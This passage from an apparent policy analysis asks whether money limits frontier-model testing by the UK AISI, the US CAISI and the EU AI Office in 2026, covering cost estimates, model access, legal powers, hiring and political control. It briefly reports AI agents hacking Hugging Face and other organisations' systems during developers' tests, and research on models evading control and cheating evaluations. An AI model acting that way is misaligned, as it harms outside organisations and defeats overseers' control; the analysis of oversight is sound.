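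With $10 million, the body could test nine models once, or three models at three stages of development. METR counted four new frontier models during the laboratory trial. At that rate, there would be about 26 in a year, and the body would have to leave nearly two in three untested. It could commission one new question set the size of the Virology Capabilities Test, with about $0.3 million left for other experts, but it could not afford a set as expensive as LAB-Bench.

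A laboratory trial would not fit the budget either, unless developers supplied the computing for free. That would save $2.25 million, which, together with the money left over, would pay for one trial at $1.9 million. The body would then depend on companies for access to every closed model it tested.

With £60 million, the choice would be how deeply to test each model. Sixty tests could cover three versions of each of 20 models: an early one, the one due for release, and the public one with its final safeguards. The technical staff could form separate teams for chemistry and biology, cyber, and autonomy, which are the main areas in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The budget also covers the two trials a year that METR suggests, each the size of the first one. A single trial with 870 people could cost up to £8 million, and paying for it would mean giving up the two smaller trials and the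 computing for about 25 tests.

The least certain assumptions are the technical time per test and the price of computing. The table shows how many tests each plan could fund at different values of these two. In each case, the split of the plan's budget between staff and computing changes so that technical staff still spend half their time testing.

| Technical time per test | Plan | Developer pays for computing | $250,000 per test | $750,000 per test |
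|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a person-year | $10 million | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| | £60 million | 178 | 92 | 46 |
| One person-year | $10 million | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| | £60 million | 89 | 60 | 37 |
| Two person-years | $10 million | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| | £60 million | 44 | 36 | 26 |

Either doubling the staff time or tripling the price of computing cuts the smaller plan from nine tests to five and the larger one from 60 to 36 or 37. Tools that speed up the reading of transcripts could therefore be worth as much to a testing body as free access to models.

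Gundlach and colleagues found yearly increases ranging from threefold to 18-fold. After an 18-fold increase, the computing for one test would cost $4.5 million, and the smaller budget would pay for one test a year and the larger one for nine. Most testers would cut the number of attempts or the tokens allowed for each long before costs rose that far, and those cuts could hide an improvement in a model's capabilities.

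## Judging whether money limits what gets tested

Money probably limits how many models CAISI can test and how thoroughly, but it does not explain the largest gaps in the public record of 2026. AISI, the best funded of the three bodies, could not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 because it had no access to the model. CAISI reportedly had to stop publishing its assessments in June, although its funding had not changed. The EU AI Office gained strong legal powers in August, but by early December there was no public sign that it had completed a model evaluation.

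### From money to findings

The argument for larger budgets is that money buys staff and computing, which widen a body's testing scope and so help it find dangers that everyone would otherwise have missed. Testing scope means the models and risks a body covers and how thoroughly, how often and at what stage it tests.

AISI's growth from 14 researchers to more than 100 technical staff shows that a government can build a testing team by funding one. But money can also go unspent. NIST committed only about three quarters of its AI money in fiscal year 2025, and the AI Office took over a year longer than planned to reach 140 staff.

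Hiring more staff lets a body test more models only until it reaches another limit. The number of models it can test in a year is capped by the lowest of three figures: how many models developers give it access to, how many its staff can handle, and how many its computing budget covers. Suppose a body has the money for nine full tests a year. If developers offer it 12 models, extra money could raise the number of tests to 12 at most. If they offer it six, extra money could pay for deeper tests of those six but would not increase the number of models tested.

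Anyone can download open models, so a shortage of staff or computing power is more likely to limit testing of open models than of closed ones.

It is harder to show that testing with a wider scope finds dangers others would have missed, since the developer might have found the same fault a week later. Transformer wrote that AISI routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies overlook. Such a claim could be checked by giving two teams the same model and comparing the faults they find. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by multiplying two counts and dividing by the overlap. If one team finds ten faults, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults. AISI and CAISI have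 an agreement to share research and could run such a comparison.

More tests of finished models would probably not have caught the security incidents of summer 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs. It found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. These incidents happened during the companies' own tests. An outside body that receives a model for a few weeks before release would not normally see the records of those tests, however large its budget.

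### The public record since 2025

Publications are a rough measure of testing, because these bodies also do work that they never publish.

| | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with published results (examples) | Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3 | DeepSeek models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 | No completed evaluation known |
| Main subjects | Cyber, biology and chemistry, autonomy, safeguards, influence on people | Cyber, biology and chemistry, hijacking of agents, censorship in Chinese models | Cyber, CBRN, loss of control and manipulation, all in preparation |
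| Stage of testing | Before and after release | Before and after release, but with few published results from before release | Unknown |
| Vulnerabilities credited by OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026, according to Transformer | Several | None | Not covered |

AISI has the broadest record. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023, but it mainly describes trends across models, so readers cannot tell which tests each model went through. AISI's 2026 cyber evaluations give results for named models from Anthropic and Chinese companies. AISI also lists research on whether AI systems could copy themselves, evade control or influence people's views, but does not say how many models it has examined for each risk.

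In a presentation of 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) described four kinds of testing at CAISI. The centre measures general skills such as software engineering and mathematics, looks for dangerous capabilities in cyber, chemistry and biology, evaluates Chinese models soon after release, and checks how easily attackers can hijack AI agents. Its published results for named models mostly concern Chinese models. They include a report on DeepSeek's models and another on how those models advance the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. CAISI has also published research on how agents cheat in evaluations, and three sets of guidelines on evaluating and monitoring AI.

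AISI and CAISI seldom state how many days before release they received a closed model, so readers cannot tell whether more staff would have finished more tests in time. The timing is clearer for Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in the second half of July 2026. AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of its cyber capabilities before the end of that month, according to a letter to the commerce secretary by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. At their present size, the two bodies can therefore produce a preliminary assessment of an open model within about two weeks, at least for one kind of risk.

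Transformer's comparison of credited vulnerabilities covers only a few safety documents, often called system cards, from one summer, and the pattern was different a year earlier. In September 2025, OpenAI publicly credited CAISI with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, used together, could have let an attacker take over the agent's session. Anthropic described its work with CAISI and the UK institute the same month.

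CAISI's budget was almost certainly no larger in 2025 than in 2026, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for the missing credits. A fuller count would cover every system card since 2025 and record separately whether each body tested the model, whether it found anything and whether the developer credited it.

### Voluntary access

AISI was testing other new models that autumn, so it had the staff and money to test Mythos 5.1. But it had no access to the model, and neither did any other organisation outside the US. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to an earlier version, Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic's selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

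Access does not follow the size of the budget. CAISI has about a seventh of AISI's budget but seems to have better formal terms of access than ENISA had. NIST's presentation lists agreements with three frontier developers. The agreements give the centre access to models before and after release and waive the developers' terms of service so that its staff can try to break a model's safeguards.

Access to models doesn't depend only on developers. Transformer reported that the US administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026. The reason for the restriction on Mythos 5.1 is not public, but if it was a similar control, AISI could not have obtained the model even if Anthropic had been willing to provide it.

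Money may still help over several years. Developers gain more from a tester that finds faults they can fix, and a well-funded team is likely to find more of them. AISI's early access to many models may be partly due to its size. If so, a body with low funding for a long period could lose access as well as staff, and a study of one year's tests would not show the connection.

### Legal power and the AI Office

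If the main obstacle is that developers can refuse access, a legal power to demand access should make a visible difference. The AI Office has had that power since 2 August 2026, but its unit that evaluates frontier models has only around 40 people. AISI has many technical staff but no power over developers.

The Office was in a weak position before its powers began in August. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, but Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because it came at short notice. A Commission spokesman promised that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. On 31 July, two days before they began, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies about the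 hacking incidents (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

The first formal requests for information followed within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but 24 August is more likely because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August.

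The Commission sent two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, testing by independent experts and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. It left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. That set dealt with copyright and transparency, so the number of companies is a poor guide to how many models the Office is examining for danger.

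DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that all the companies had replied by 9 November and that the Office was still analysing the answers. Three days earlier, the Office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

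A shortage of staff could explain why the Office had not evaluated a model after four months, but so could the order of steps in the AI Act. Christoph explains that the Office can evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or when its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Office was still reading the replies in November, so it would not normally have reached that stage.

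The Commission said in September that it was building secure environments for its own tests of the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

On 27 November the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations". In an embedded evaluation, independent evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. These evaluators could see the test records in which Anthropic found its three incidents. The Commission asked basic questions about who should qualify, how long the access should last and what the evaluators could publish. These questions suggest that the Office's methods for such work are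 still at an early stage, and more money would not immediately change that.

ENISA's access to Mythos 5 is weak evidence that the new powers work. The access became public on 10 September, more than five weeks after the powers began. But *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Brussels had been negotiating for access and that it went to ENISA. Anthropic had also made ENISA an offer before August. The prospect of compulsion may have sped up the talks, but ENISA might have gained access without it.

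The AI Act may also not cover the stage at which the summer's incidents happened. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although not tests in real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx's summary of a Euronews report, experts therefore doubted that the Act covered the incidents, while a Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the case the first test of enforcement. Until the dispute is settled, the Office would not know whether it may examine such tests, even with a larger budget.

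### Pay and hiring rules

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the clearest official argument that CAISI's limit is people. He told Congress in July 2026 that recruiting talented people to test models "does require resources", FedScoop reported. NIST ended its March presentation by asking its outside advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

A bigger budget would only partly solve CAISI's recruitment problem, though Kratsios treated it as one that money could solve. Suppose a specialist earns $500,000 at an AI company, and CAISI's pay rules allow at most $170,000, roughly the highest salary in NIST's request for 2027. Doubling CAISI's budget would let it make twice as many offers at $170,000, but not raise any of them. If the specialist refuses because of the salary, the post stays empty and the money goes unspent. In that case, special pay rules or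 staff loaned from other organisations would help more than a larger appropriation.

AISI's hiring is evidence against a strict version of this argument. It has recruited people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although a government body can hardly match those companies' pay. Interesting work, early access to models and a stable employer may partly make up for the difference. CAISI offers at least the interesting work and early access, but it was unstable in 2026. The Associated Press reported departures from the centre in November.

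With the short "tours of duty" that Kratsios wants, experts soon leave and take what they have learned with them. The tours can also give testing work to people with close ties to developers. In July Transformer identified Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, as CAISI's head of AI safety. By September, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) described him as a US government adviser and a member of OpenAI's board. If he held both roles at once, the centre would need clear rules to keep him away from decisions about OpenAI's models.

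Partnerships can allow more testing without new government posts. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. That is more models than CAISI could put through a full set of tests on $10 million a year. But one set of questions covers a single subject and is far less thorough than a full test. The first benchmark also came about 20 months after the partnership was announced in February 2025, which is slow.

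### Confidential results

CAISI may do much more than it publishes. Its agreements with developers provide for sharing results confidentially so that they can improve their safeguards. It also leads a taskforce on national security risks whose members include the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. One of the taskforce's goals is to pass findings to security agencies. CAISI could therefore test a model, report a serious flaw to the developer and the agencies, and publish nothing.

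Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models in July. In October, CAISI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. The practices drew on CAISI's experience of running secure tests of frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

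Confidentiality does not fully explain why CAISI gets less credit than AISI, because AISI also works closely with developers and sees unreleased models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic name it in their documents. CAISI may have asked the companies not to name it, or it may have found less. The two institutes also share results, so a developer might credit AISI for a flaw that both had seen. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website on testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, which made CAISI's work harder to follow.

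Because of this secrecy, a larger budget could pay for more tests without leading to more published reports. Congress could check by asking the centre to tell it in confidence how many tests it has run.

### Political control of CAISI

The politics of 2026 affected who led CAISI and what the public could read, and in neither case was the budget the cause.

Accounts of the change of leadership in April differ. Unnamed sources cited in Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* said that the Commerce Department had picked Collin Burns to run the centre but chose Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. A department official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after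 realising he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company.

If the Post's account is correct, the decision also made recruitment harder. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A candidate from Anthropic would now risk losing the job within days, and a higher salary would only partly offset that risk.

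Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting head (Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*). The centre still had no permanent head in November. A long vacancy can delay hiring and new agreements even when money is available, though there is no public evidence that this one has delayed a test.

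The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government carried out an executive order on AI, which President Trump had signed on 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story.

Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials that CAISI's published research helped American developers and should continue as far as possible, according to a press release from his office (2026). In the letter, he praised the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Six weeks later, Khanna asked the commerce secretary to justify the halt and the leadership changes.

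Carrying out the order explains the halt less well as time passes. The order required a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August, and a White House official said the government had met that deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. If work on the order caused the pause, August would have been a natural time to end it, but in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. Other parts of the order may have taken longer.

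The halt was partial, since the Kimi K3 assessment came out in July and the ten incident practices in October. Khanna's narrower complaint was that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. A lack of money is unlikely to explain that gap, because the centre had already done this kind of work on DeepSeek and the administration's AI Action Plan called for it. It is unclear whether CAISI has stopped the tests or only stopped publishing the results.

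Stopping publication makes CAISI's tests less useful, because outside researchers can no longer check the methods or build on the results, but it doesn't by itself reduce what CAISI tests. Some critics fear that the centre's informal reporting to a White House office could lead officials to alter or play down findings. Others told the Associated Press that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, leaving CAISI with a larger budget but less freedom to report its findings.

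### Telling a money limit from another limit

Three questions help to identify what is holding a testing body back:

1. What did the body decline or delay? If it had access to a model but put off the test because it lacked people or computing, the limit was money or hiring. If it never had access, more money would not have helped at the time.
2. What did the body say it lacked? A request for a larger budget is weak evidence, because most agencies want one. A complaint about missing access, unclear law or unfilled posts is more informative, since a body gains less from inventing it.
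3. What changed when its funds or staff changed? If testing rises after an increase, money was probably a limit. If testing or publication changes while money stays the same, the cause lies elsewhere.

Vacancies help show whether a body is short of money or struggling to hire. Unfilled posts and unspent funds suggest a hiring problem. If every post is filled and there is still a backlog of models to test, the body needs more money.

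| | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined or delayed | Tests of Mythos 5.1 | Publication of assessments | Its own model evaluations |
| Said it lacked | Access to Mythos 5.1 | Recruits, and money to attract them | A full picture of the incidents |
| What changed | Its budget fell in April 2026, but it kept testing new models | Its budget stayed flat, but it published less | It began formal requests when it gained new powers |
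| Most likely limit | Access | Politics for publication, money and hiring for testing | Time and method so far |

The evidence so far suggests that money does not limit what AISI tests. AISI says on its website that it has "the resources we need to move fast", but it is also recruiting, which gives it a reason to sound well funded. Its work since its budget was cut in April is better evidence. In that time it has helped to assess Kimi K3 within weeks of its release and has worked on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But half a year is a short period, and AISI may have absorbed the cut by making fewer grants or leaving posts empty. Skipping models that developers had offered, or testing each one for fewer risks, would suggest that money had become a limit.

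Money probably limits CAISI's testing, though the evidence is indirect. Its budget is small, and an official who reports to the president has said that it needs more. But CAISI is not known to have turned down a model because it could not afford the test. Applying the third question to publication gives a clearer answer. The budget stayed level through June while the reports largely stopped, so the administration's instruction was almost certainly the cause.

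A larger appropriation for fiscal year 2027 would better show whether money limits what CAISI tests, as long as Congress looks at more than the number of published reports. If money is the limit, CAISI should test more models or test them for more risks once it has $15 million and has filled its new posts. If the money remained unspent, hiring rules or the lack of a permanent head would be more likely to be limiting its testing.

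The AI Office's powers changed in August while its staff stayed roughly the same, and it sent its first formal requests 22 days later, so its legal powers had limited what it could demand. It is too early to say what limits its testing. In late 2025 the Commission considered its staff sufficient for supervising models, but that was before it had to read companies' formal replies or plan its own tests. It expects to hire about 40 people for the two enforcement units in 2027. If evaluations begin only once those people arrive, staff was probably the limit. If evaluations begin earlier, after the January workshop and once the test environments are complete, the delay had more to do with method and preparation.

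Each of the three bodies could mostly settle whether money limits its testing by publishing a yearly list of the models developers offered it, which ones it tested and which it turned down, with a reason for each refusal. The list would not need to include test results.
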